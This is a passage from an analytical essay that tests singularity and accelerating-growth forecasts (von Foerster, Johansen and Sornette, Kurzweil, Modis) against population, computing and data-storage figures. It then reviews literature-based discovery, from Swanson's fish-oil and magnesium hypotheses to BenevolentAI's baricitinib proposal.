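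The growth rate was a much earlier sign that the formula would fail. The formula gives a growth rate of p/(t0 − t), which was 1.6 percent in 1963, when the actual rate in FRED's *Population Growth for World* was 2.1 percent. The formula required the rate to keep rising, but according to Our World in Data, the actual rate peaked at 2.2 percent in 1962 and 1963 and has since halved. By 1982 the formula required a higher rate than the world had ever reached. The forecast for total population was still roughly on target in 1990, although the growth rate had been falling for a generation.

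Demographers explain the slowdown by the demographic transition, in which a society moves from high death and birth rates to low ones. Deaths usually fall first, so the population surges, and growth slows when births fall too. This accounts for both the early lead over the curve and the later shortfall. *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science*, from Czech public television's ČT24, lists the usual reasons why births fell: family planning, women's education, contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which let parents have fewer children and still expect some to survive. Von Foerster had treated communication as a reason for faster growth, but it also spread education and knowledge of contraception, which slowed growth.

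Yakovenko refitted the curve with data up to 2023. He plotted 1/N against time, because a hyperbola with p = 1 then becomes a straight line that hits zero at t0. The data from 1700 to 2000 fall close to such a line, which would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 the points bend away from it. Before 1700 a much slower curve fits better, so von Foerster's single formula for two thousand years combined two regimes.

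Yakovenko then altered the formula so that the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. The new formula already looks doubtful, because the UN's population estimate for 2025 has reached his maximum and the population is still growing by about 70 million a year. He fitted World Bank data, though, which run slightly lower. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

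### A later date from the same method

Johansen and Sornette (2001) extended the method to world output and stock-market indices in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They concluded that population and the economy were both heading for a break in 2052, give or take ten years.

Their simplest fits gave later dates: 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P. They distrusted these dates because many different curves fit noisy data almost equally well. A larger exponent can offset a later date. When they fixed the population date at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, the exponent p came out at 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and all three curves captured the acceleration. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of von Foerster's model, gets a reasonable fit even with a date near 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

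To narrow the range, Johansen and Sornette added a wave to the curve:

N = A + B·(t0 − t)^z + D·(t0 − t)^z·cos(ω·ln(t0 − t) + φ)

The last term makes growth swing above and below the trend, in cycles that each shrink by a factor of about 2.8 as t0 approaches. The best fit gave 2056, and another solution gave 2079. They then refitted the curve after removing a few points from the start or end of the population series, or adding one. Seven of the eight versions gave a date within ten years of 2052, and the exception was the version that stopped in 1970.

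The ten-year margin therefore describes how far the date moves when a few data points change. It does not include the chance that the formula itself is wrong, which is why the 1960 forecast failed. The new formula also has seven adjustable numbers, fitted to only a small set of population estimates. For the Dow, Johansen and Sornette discarded most of their fits because the parameters fell outside ranges suggested by earlier stock-market crashes. Discarding them is defensible if crashes and two centuries of economic growth follow the same law, but it also makes agreement between the two less surprising.

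They did make one checkable forecast, that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking it with a handful of salt. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. To reach 100,000 in 2026, it would have had to grow to two and a half times that level in under three years.

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) shows that applying von Foerster's method to world output from the year 1 to 1973 gives an "economic doomsday" of 23 July 2005, a date that has also passed.

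Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth was already slowing, and argued that this was compatible with their result. A coin spinning on a table, for example, wobbles faster and faster and would in theory turn infinitely many times, but friction stops it. They took the slowdown after about 1970 as the start of a similar change of regime. In *Models of the World human population growth* (2009), the physicist Golosovsky likewise considers whether the demographic transition is a phase transition, like water freezing, that affects every part of life.

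This argument has some merit, because the curve did end in a discontinuity, as its mathematics suggested it must. But the break led to slower growth. Because the argument counts both faster and slower growth as signs of the coming transition, very little could count against it.

The most useful part of their paper for the information argument is a model of how separate feedbacks combine. Let A be knowledge and K capital:

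dA/dt = b·A^θ·K^β

dK/dt = s·A^(1−α)·K^α

Here b and s are constants, and α lies between 0 and 1. With capital fixed, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time (a finite-time singularity) only if θ is above 1. When capital also grows, the condition becomes θ + β > 1, because knowledge helps to build the capital that produces more knowledge. With θ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, neither feedback is enough by itself, but together they produce a singularity. A weak feedback within research therefore does not rule out a singularity in the wider economy. Researchers would have to measure the real exponents to find out whether they add up to more than 1, and they cannot do that by fitting hyperbolas to totals.

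### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argues that people use the tools of one stage of technology to build the next, so each stage comes sooner than the last. In his account, an individual technology follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and by the time it levels off, engineers are working on a replacement with a higher limit.

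Kurzweil's main example is computing. He traced the calculations per second that a thousand dollars could buy through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology levelled off or was replaced, but the overall curve kept rising. By his figures, the number of calculations doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

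A series of S-curves can add up to steady exponential growth. If a new technology arrives every ten years with ten times the ceiling of the last, the total rises about tenfold per decade. If the arrivals also come closer together, growth is faster than exponential. Kurzweil called the computing trend a double exponential, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially:

x = e^(a·e^(bt)), which gives dx/dt = b·x·ln x

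This has the same form as the growth that follows from his rule for the value of a database, and it never reaches infinity. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that growth would remain finite, but wrote that it would become so extreme that it would look like a rupture in history.

Unlike von Foerster's t0, Kurzweil's date of 2045 is the year in which a rising curve crosses a threshold that Kurzweil chose. He estimated that a thousand dollars would buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world spent about a trillion dollars a year, it would add 10^35 calculations per second annually. He put one human brain at 10^16 and all human brains together at 10^26. The machines built in that year would have a billion times the capacity of humanity, which he considered enough to call a singularity.

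With a threshold a thousand times lower and a doubling time of one year, the date would be about 2035. Kurzweil expected machine capacity to overtake the capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s, but did not think this change would be profound enough to count as the singularity. The calculation also treats processing capacity as intelligence, and Vinge's logarithm rule for software gives some reason to doubt that.

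In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2029 as the date for machines that match human intelligence and 2045 as the date for the singularity. He told the *Guardian* that June that by 2045 people would expand their intelligence a millionfold by merging with machines. His 2005 prediction for 2045 was about how much hardware the world would build in a year, but this one is about what people will be able to do.

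The shortening of the doubling time is easier to test than the date. If it had continued from 2001, the doubling time should have fallen well below a year. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch examined 470 graphics processors (the chips that run most AI) released between 2006 and 2021, and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. They measured 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out the gains AI developers have made by calculating with less precise numbers. Even so, the result fits ordinary exponential growth much better than a double exponential.

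### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart that runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. Its horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and its vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall near a straight line. Early milestones are hundreds of millions of years apart, agriculture and writing a few thousand years, and the telephone and the computer only decades.

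Such a line is easy to produce by accident. Suppose someone lists one important event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The intervals are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, each nine-tenths of the age of the earlier event, and the points form a perfect straight line. The line shows only that the compiler recalls the recent past in finer detail. The chart's layout also makes such a line more likely, because each interval must end before the present and so cannot be longer than the age of the event that begins it.

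The date on which the milestones converge is also a problem, because the chart measures age from the present and the intervals therefore shrink towards the year in which someone draws it. A compiler in 1800 who remembered recent events in the same way would have found the milestones crowding towards 1800. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a related objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), arguing that exponential curves look steep from every point.

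Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked events to suit his argument by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's calendar of cosmic history. The points are more scattered, but the trend remains. This is a good reply to that charge, but it does less to address the bias towards recent events, because everyone who compiled a list lived in recent times and knew far more about the last few centuries than about the Cambrian period.

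### Exponential or logistic

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had assembled much of this material himself, and he drew the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he reduced the lists to 28 milestones and assumed that all were equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the length of the quiet period that followed, so

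complexity added = constant / time to the next milestone

Complexity therefore grows by definition as the intervals shrink. Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the result. He preferred the logistic because he held that natural growth always meets a limit, and he concluded that the rate of change was near its peak and would soon begin to fall.

The two curves stay close together longer when the ceiling is higher. In one example, three stocks start at 1 and initially double at almost the same pace. One has no ceiling, and the others follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000.

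| Doubling periods | No ceiling | Ceiling 10,000 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

After six periods the lowest stock is 6 percent below the highest, which is less than the typical error in von Foerster's population fit. Four periods later it is at half its ceiling and half the exponential value. The percentage by which a logistic stock falls short of the exponential is almost the same as the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. A small gap is even harder to see when an analyst must estimate the starting value and growth rate from the same data, because small changes in either estimate can hide it.

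Modis's preference for the logistic therefore rests mostly on his principle that growth must eventually level off. That principle does not determine where the ceiling is, so the curve could still rise a millionfold before reaching it.

Kurzweil argues that such critics mistake the limit of one technology for the limit of the whole trend. Replying in 2011 to the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, he pointed out that engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and that the pressure to find something better then led to the transistor. He also argues that the ultimate physical limits of computation are so high that they will not matter for most of this century.

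The reply explains how growth can continue past the limit of a particular device, but wanting a successor does not guarantee that one exists. Airlines would have liked faster aircraft, yet airliners' cruising speed has hardly changed since the 1960s, and Concorde retired in 2003 without a replacement. Computer makers have been luckier, because they could turn to parallel processors when clock speeds stalled.

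Modis returned to his forecast twenty years later, in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022). By his count, the exponential curve had predicted five new milestones in the meantime, and he had seen none. His logistic curve puts the next two at about 2033 and 2078. Checking predictions against later events is a fairer test than fitting another curve, but someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. Someone compiling the list in 2026 might well include machines that write and converse, which would put a milestone several years earlier than Modis's logistic curve predicts.

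### Has everyday innovation sped up?

Nordmann questioned whether technological progress was accelerating by comparing his grandmother's lifetime with his own. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought his own life had brought less change, mainly information technology and the contraceptive pill, along with moon landings that led to little. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since about 1750 to the spread of capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, and did not consider this the same as technological progress.

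His comparison is a useful corrective to charts of computers, but he chose his milestones as freely as Kurzweil did. Some of his evidence is also wrong. He wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated" in developed countries, but the age-adjusted death rate from stroke in the United States fell by well over half between 1970 and 2008. He was also writing when smartphones were new, and a list that ended in 2026 would have more entries.

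Nordmann also mocked the forecast that brain-machine interfaces would match the speed of speech by 2020. People could use them to send a computer 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006, and he doubted the forecast because this took so much concentration. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words per minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The forecast failed, but Nordmann had underrated the technology, since attempting to speak takes much less effort than picking out letters. Progress did slow considerably, although the devices differ too much for an exact comparison. Assuming five letters to a word, the rate doubled about every 11 months between 2002 and 2006, and about every three years from then until 2023.

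Kurzweil measures everyday change by the time an invention takes to reach a quarter of the American population. By his figures the telephone took 35 years, television 26, the personal computer 16 and the World Wide Web seven. This is good evidence that inventions spread faster than they used to, but weaker evidence that they change everyday life more, because the Web reached homes that already had telephone lines and computers, while telephone companies had to string wires to every house.

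Kurzweil also limits his law to information technology, where he can measure capacity and price, and does not claim that cars or houses improve exponentially, so much of Nordmann's list does not count against it. But this restriction matters less because he expects medicine and other fields to become information technologies and then improve at the same pace. Nordmann had considered that step. Chips that run many tests on a single drop of blood can multiply the number of measurements, but he saw little use for them without great advances in biology, since doctors already had more physiological information than they could put to good use.

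## The growth of the world's stored information since 1986

The information argument begins with the claim that the world's stored information keeps growing. Researchers can test this without a list of milestones by counting disks, tapes and books and adding up how much they hold. Runaway growth would appear in such a count as a rising percentage growth rate.

### The inventory of 1986 to 2007

In 2011 the social scientist Martin Hilbert and the telecommunications engineer Priscila López published a count of the world's stored information in *Science*. They tracked 60 technologies, from vinyl records and X-ray film to hard disks and mobile phones, about twice as many as earlier counts covered. They estimated that in 2007 the world could store about 290 exabytes (2.9 × 10^20 bytes). An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, and a thousand exabytes make a zettabyte (ZB).

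These are "optimally compressed" bytes. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined one bit as the amount of information that halves the receiver's uncertainty. Anything the receiver could have predicted, such as a background that stays the same from one frame of a film to the next, adds no information. Compression programs remove this redundancy, so a file's size after the best available compression approximates the information in it.

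Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, give the example of one megabyte of disk space filled with video. In 1986 the video was uncompressed, and the best methods of 2007 could have compressed it to a sixtieth of its size, so it counts as only 0.017 megabytes. With the usual compression of 1993 the same disk space counts as 0.33 megabytes, with that of 2000 as 0.45, and with that of 2007 as a full megabyte. Counting only hardware would leave out this part of the growth.

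The 2011 paper gave yearly growth rates, r, and the doubling time follows as ln 2 / ln(1 + r):

| Capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 1.5 years | about 15,000 times |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years | 178 times |
| Storage | 23% | 3.3 years | 77 times |

Storage grew slowest of the three. Hilbert and López later revised the totals to 2.6 exabytes in 1986 and 309 exabytes in 2007, and the growth rates to about 25 percent a year for storage and 61 percent for computing. World population grew by about 1.5 percent a year in this period, which accounts for most of the difference from the 2011 rates, so those were probably rates per person. At 25 percent a year, the total doubles every 3.1 years, which fits Hilbert's statement in Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps* that storage capacity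 doubles about every three years.

The growth rate fell and then recovered. The world could store 15.8 exabytes in 1993 and about 54 in 2000. Capacity grew by 29 percent a year from 1986 to 1993, 19 percent from 1993 to 2000 and 28 percent from 2000 to 2007. Three periods are too few to estimate the feedback exponent, but these rates give no reason to think it was above 1.

By the rates in the table, processing power per stored byte rose almost two hundredfold between 1986 and 2007. This is more favorable to the information argument, because the raw computing power available to search archives grew faster than the archives did.

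### Data created and data kept

The usual figures for later years come from the market-research company IDC, which publishes two series that are easy to confuse. One measures how much data people and machines create each year, most of which nobody keeps, and the other measures the installed capacity of the world's storage devices.

IDC estimated that 33 ZB of data were created in 2018 and forecast 175 ZB for 2025. Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* gives the annual growth rate as 61 percent, but the two figures imply 27 percent. IDC more recently forecast that data creation would quadruple from its 2024 level to 718 ZB in 2030, according to a Nikkei report cited in Asianet Newsable's *WDC, STX Stocks Slide Up To 10%*. That implies about 180 ZB in 2024 and growth of 26 percent a year.

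Storage capacity is far smaller. IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* puts it at 7.9 ZB for 2021, and an earlier IDC forecast, reported in Digitalisation World's *Data storage crisis ahead?*, projected that the installed base would grow by 19.2 percent a year. At that rate, capacity would reach about 16 ZB in 2025, though a real count could differ considerably from this projection.

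| Year | Data created in the year | Storage capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | | 0.31 ZB |
| 2018 | 33 ZB | |
| 2021 | | 7.9 ZB |
| 2024 | about 180 ZB | |
| 2025 | about 225 ZB (projected) | about 16 ZB (projected) |
| 2030 | 718 ZB (forecast) | |

The world's storage devices could have held about 7 percent of the new data created in 2025, even if they had started the year empty. Much of the rest is video that people stream and sensor readings that a machine uses once and overwrites.

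From 2007 to 2021 capacity grew by about 26 percent a year, almost exactly the earlier rate, though the comparison is rough because IDC counts hardware capacity without adjusting for compression. Seagate, one of the two largest makers of hard drives, shipped 695 exabytes of data-centre drives in its 2026 financial year, more than twice what the world could store in 2007. That was 40 percent more than the year before. MarketBeat's *Seagate Technology Sees Widening Storage Gap, Plans Bigger Buybacks* reports that the company's chief financial officer, Gianluca Romano, described growth in the mid-20-percent range as a reasonable model for the next two to three years. That is close to the historical rate and equals a doubling about every three years.

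### Storage becomes dearer

The price of storage per byte fell for most of the computer age, but recently it has risen. According to Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, a 4-terabyte hard drive now costs about $240, up from about $120 a year earlier, and an 8-terabyte drive costs about $400, up from about $200. Solid-state drives, which store data on memory chips, have also roughly doubled in price. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026) reported in June that contract prices for hard drives had risen for five quarters in a row.

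The cause is demand from data centres, which take about 90 percent of the capacity that Seagate ships. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI infrastructure fuels rising cloud storage demand across data centres*, reports that customers are already trying to secure drives for 2029. Romano said the gap between supply and demand was widening. Manufacturers have been slow to expand production, and Toshiba's plan to double its output of data-centre drives by fiscal 2027 would be its first major investment in hard drives in about five years. In June 2025, before most of the price rise, IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) described storage growth as marked by "uncertainty and restraint".

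Drive technology is still improving despite the shortage. Seagate's newest drives hold 40 terabytes, and Romano said that the parts the company makes itself still get cheaper per terabyte. Seagate's gross margin has reached 60 percent, which means that much of the price increase has gone to the company. The shortage shows that growth in storage depends on factories and investment as well as on ideas. In Johansen and Sornette's model, capital has to grow along with knowledge, and here it has lagged.

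### Why bytes are a poor measure of knowledge

Even if the supply problem disappeared and storage doubled every year, it would still be unclear how much more anyone knew, because several quite different things can increase a byte count.

Estimates of the world's information count many copies. IDC (2025) includes replicated data in its total for data created. Hilbert and López removed repetition within files but not between them, so a film on a million disks counts a million times. They also compare their figures for television with an earlier estimate from the University of California, Berkeley. The world's stations produced about 69 petabytes of original programmes in 2002, while television sets displayed about 1.1 million petabytes in 2000, some 16,000 times as much.

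Video distorts the total even when it is original. Hilbert and López estimate that a minute of colour television contains as much information as about 12 million written words, because it would take that many to describe every visible detail of movement and colour. The English Wikipedia has roughly five billion words, so by this measure seven hours of television contain more information. Shannon's measure is also highest for pure noise, which no program can predict or compress, so a disk full of random digits would count as full of information.

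Some data consists of readings that nobody looks at. IDC expected that connected devices such as meters and cameras would create 90 of the 175 ZB of data it forecast for 2025. A long temperature record can settle a scientific question, but most of these readings show no change.

Hilbert and López knew that their unit does not measure value. They argued that researchers must count bits before they can ask what those bits are worth in money, attention or anything else. They also imagined putting all the world's archives on one giant disk and using a program to compress every passage shared between files. The result would be the world's unique information, and repeating the exercise later would show how much had been added. This would remove copies but not noise or falsehoods, and machine-written text can add new wording without adding new facts.

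Testing the information argument requires measuring how much the output of sound new findings rises as the archive grows. Suppose the number of findings that others had checked grew by 4 percent a year while storage grew by 25 percent. Findings would then rise as the 0.18 power of storage (ln 1.04 / ln 1.25 ≈ 0.18), so a doubling of the archive would accompany only 13 percent more findings. Even this relationship might not be causal, because a third factor such as research spending could drive both. A better test would also record how often people retrieve old items and whether what they find changes their results.

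### The energy objection

Some critics accept the growth in data but argue that it must run into a physical limit. The biomathematician Lahoz-Beltra (2014) argues in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* that this limit is electricity. He uses "noosphere", an older term for the sphere of human thought, to mean the Internet. He starts with 1,000 exabytes in 2013, assumes exponential growth, and concludes that by about 2062 the Internet would need all the world's electricity, the output of some 1,500 nuclear power stations. The singularity would then be out of reach without a new kind of computer.

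Lahoz-Beltra makes a serious mistake in the calculation. He says that data double every two years but sets the growth constant k in y = y0·e^(kt) to 2, which makes the data grow 7.4-fold every year. A two-year doubling requires a k of ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35. Elsewhere in the essay he assumes a doubling every 12 months, and his total for 2045 follows from that assumption.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Exabytes in 2045 |
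|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years, k = 0.35 | 1.4 times | 6.6 × 10^7 |
| Doubling every year, k = 0.69 | 2 times | 4.3 × 10^12 |
| k = 2 | 7.4 times | 6.2 × 10^30 |

He bases his figure for 2030 (about 10^17 exabytes) on one assumption and his figure for 2045 on another, so his projected Internet holds far less in 2045 than in 2030. Even the two-year doubling is too fast for storage. It gives 64 ZB in 2025, four times the projection from IDC's figures, whereas a three-year doubling gives 16 ZB.

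The electricity figures do not depend on any of these curves. Lahoz-Beltra puts information technology's share of electricity at 2 percent at the start, 66 percent in 2045 and 100 percent in 2062. This is a linear rise of two percentage points a year, which implies 26 percent for 2025. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Lahoz-Beltra's share covers more than data centres, but the total is still below 3 percent after adding the agency's earlier estimate for data networks.

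He went wrong because he assumed that storing more data must take proportionally more power. A new hard drive holds many times what an old one held and uses about the same power. If all 16 ZB of world capacity consisted of 40-terabyte drives using 10 watts each, it would need 400 million drives and 4 gigawatts, a little over 0.1 percent of the world's electricity. Actual drives are smaller on average, so the real figure is probably several times higher, but storage still uses only a small part of data centres' electricity, most of which goes to computing and cooling.

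The objection still holds in a weaker form. Energy use equals the amount of data times the energy per byte, so it stays level only while the energy per byte falls as fast as the data grow. If drives stopped improving now and storage kept growing by 25 percent a year, that 0.1 percent would become 100 percent in about 30 years. Computing is closer to the limit. The agency expects data centres to use just under 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, about double their share in 2024. If the share kept doubling every six years, it would reach 100 percent around 2060, coincidentally close to Lahoz-Beltra's date. Growth would slow long before then because electricity would become too expensive.

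Lahoz-Beltra's remedy was an Internet that grows and shrinks with the power supply, which he modelled on foxes and rabbits:

dE/dt = E·(k1 − k3·N)

dN/dt = N·(−k2 + k3·E)

Here E is electrical energy, the prey, and N is the size of the Internet, the predator. The two rise and fall in cycles, and neither takes over. He calls the model a metaphor, which is fair because electricity generation does not reproduce as prey do. Prices already limit growth to some extent, as recent hard drive prices show.

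### A ceiling that the data passed

Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, expected growth to stop for a different reason. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to yearly figures for data created from 2006 to 2012, the last of which were forecasts. Both fitted almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.9997 and 0.9999 respectively. He also extended both curves back to the year in which the world would have produced a single bit. The exponential gave 1884, which was closer than the logistic's 1897 to the average date of the early telegraphs and codes on his list.

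He nevertheless chose the logistic curve, because the exponential would give more bits than there are particles in the universe by 2342. On the logistic curve, data creation levels off at 13.2 ZB a year, reaching half that rate by mid-2015 and 90 percent of it by 2020.

| Year | Makarenko's logistic curve | His exponential curve | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 ZB | 28 ZB | 33 ZB |
| 2024 | 13 ZB | 320 ZB | about 180 ZB |
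| 2030 | 13 ZB | 3,600 ZB | 718 ZB (forecast) |

By 2018 the world was creating two and a half times his maximum. The exponential curve was much more accurate for a while, but then overshot. By these figures, data creation grew by about 54 percent a year until 2018 and 33 percent a year from then until 2024, and IDC expects 26 percent a year for the rest of the decade. The exact rates are uncertain because IDC has revised its methods over the years, but the percentage rate is falling, and hyperbolic growth requires it to rise.

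As with Modis's curve, the data were not enough to locate the ceiling. Makarenko supported his figure by postulating that people are the main source and consumers of digital data, so data would level off along with population. IDC forecast that connected devices alone would create 90 ZB in 2025, nearly seven times his limit for the whole world.

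## Discovery by searching existing papers, from 1986 to today

Archives have grown at a fairly steady rate, so they could speed up science only if researchers got more out of them. Vannevar Bush made the classic argument for this in *As We May Think* (1945). Bush, an American engineer who had coordinated some six thousand scientists during the Second World War, wanted them to turn next to making the store of knowledge more accessible. He wrote that the record was expanding very quickly, but people still searched it by the methods used "in the days of square-rigged ships". He gave the example of Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity had no influence for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to understand and extend it.

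Bush proposed the memex, a desk-sized machine that would hold its owner's books, records and letters on microfilm as "an enlarged intimate supplement to his memory". The owner could link any two items so that each would bring up the other, build long trails of such links, and give copies of the trails to colleagues. Bush estimated that someone who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill the machine. But people had to make the links, so the memex could help a reader return to a connection that someone had already noticed but could not find a new one itself.

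Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, extended the argument from speed to quality in the late 1980s. In *Hypertext Publishing and the Evolution of Knowledge* he described science as a process of variation and selection, in which people publish ideas, critics attack them, and the better ideas survive. Print slows the selection because a reader who finds a mistaken paper in one journal has no sign that another journal published a refutation a year later.

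Drexler wanted links that work in both directions, so that a critic could attach an objection to the passage it concerned, and software that let readers filter out worthless comments. Critics would then reach the right readers and have more reason to write, while authors who expected criticism would take more care. If a widely read claim had no good rebuttal attached, that would also be evidence in its favour. Tom Breeden, who reviewed the essay, thought such a system would help most with problems like acid rain, where chemists, physicists and economists need one another's work. Miller (1994), in *The Open Society and Its Media*, made a similar case for hypertext, arguing that a society's knowledge evolves in its media.

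The Web gave readers only part of this. Its links run one way, and the author of a page decides where they lead. Search engines and citation indexes let a determined reader trace links backwards. The website PubPeer accepts comments on any published paper, but most papers there have none, which usually means nobody has checked them in public. Drexler's argument that a lack of criticism is informative works only where many competent people are checking.

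### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a medical hypothesis by connecting papers that their authors had not connected. He called such hypotheses "undiscovered public knowledge". His example was Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes close up, leaving them white, numb and painful. His reasoning went as follows:

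1. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump together, and helps blood vessels to relax.
2. Another group reported that people with Raynaud's disease tend to have more viscous blood, platelets that clump more readily, and vessels that constrict too easily.
3. No published paper had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's disease.
4. Someone should therefore test it.

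If A affects B and B affects C, a researcher should test whether A affects C. In 1987, Swanson followed up by comparing 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's disease, and found no citations or other bibliographic clues that would lead a reader from one group to the other. A doctor who did an ordinary search for "Raynaud" would have found the second group, but nothing in those articles would have pointed to fish oil.

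Researchers can use the procedure in two ways. A researcher who starts with only the disease, C, has to collect everything that affects it and then everything that affects those things, which quickly produces a very long list. A researcher who already suspects a particular A only has to look for a B that it shares with C. Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program called Arrowsmith for this second, easier task. It listed the words that the titles of two sets of articles had in common, and a person then judged which words mattered.

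A clinical trial soon supported the hypothesis. In a letter to the journal that had printed his 1987 article, Swanson reported that doctors at Albany Medical College had given fish oil to Raynaud patients and found that it might improve their tolerance of cold. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989), describes a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time in the cold before an attack rose from about 31 minutes to about 47. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

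This is encouraging but weak evidence. If fish oil did nothing, chance would produce a split at least as favourable as 5 of 11 against 1 of 9 about 12 percent of the time. Nearly four decades later, fish oil is not a standard treatment, and doctors usually start with warm clothing and drugs that relax the arteries. It is also unclear how much time Swanson saved. Joel Kremer, one of the Albany doctors, had already tested fish oil on patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and may well have thought of trying it on Raynaud's disease without Swanson's method.

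### Magnesium and migraine

In his second well-known case, in 1988, Swanson listed eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine, more than in his first case. For example, magnesium inhibits spreading depression, a wave of disturbed activity across the surface of the brain that researchers associate with migraine. It also acts somewhat like the calcium-blocking drugs that some doctors prescribed for migraine. The two literatures overlapped slightly, since at least one researcher had suggested magnesium for migraine in 1985, but few people had noticed.

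The trials that followed had conflicting results. In 1996 Andreas Peikert and colleagues gave 81 patients either magnesium or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the last four weeks, the frequency of attacks had fallen by 42 percent with magnesium and 16 percent with the placebo. In the same year Volker Pfaffenrath and colleagues tried a different magnesium compound on 69 patients and found no benefit, with 29 percent of each group improving. In 2012, more than twenty years after Swanson's method suggested the link, the American Academy of Neurology rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine.

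### False leads and a later success

The main weakness of the method is that effects do not pass reliably along a chain. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and so do B and C. The correlation between A and C then lies somewhere in the range

r(AB)·r(BC) ± √((1 − r(AB)²)·(1 − r(BC)²)) = 0.25 ± 0.75

which runs from −0.5 to 1. Two true papers are therefore compatible with a treatment that helps, does nothing or does harm.

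A literature search can find plausible mechanisms for an effect that a later trial contradicts. In 1996 Smalheiser and Swanson used Arrowsmith to look for links between oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease that might explain why observational studies had suggested less dementia among women who took oestrogen after the menopause. They found several plausible mechanisms, including oestrogen's action as an antioxidant. In 2003 the Women's Health Initiative Memory Study reported a randomised trial of oestrogen combined with a progestin in 4,532 women aged 65 or over. Forty women on the hormones developed probable dementia, compared with 21 on the placebo. The result might differ in younger women or with other hormones.

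False leads also outnumber good ones, even after review. If one suggestion in a thousand is right, and a reviewer accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones, about 51 suggestions in every thousand survive, and on average fewer than one of them is right. Somebody then has to run trials to find out which, if any, are right. Developers of newer programs have often avoided such trials by checking whether their software can rediscover the fish oil and magnesium findings, which is a poor test because they know the answers in advance.

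The most convincing success came during the Covid-19 pandemic. BenevolentAI, a London company, had used software to build a large map of drugs, proteins and diseases, much of it from published papers. In February 2020 Peter Richardson and his colleagues at the company used the map to propose treating Covid-19 with baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Baricitinib calms inflammation, and it might also reduce infection because it inhibits AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. Two years later the RECOVERY trial reported results for 8,156 patients in British hospitals. Within 28 days, 12 percent of those given baricitinib had died, compared with 14 percent of those given only the usual care.

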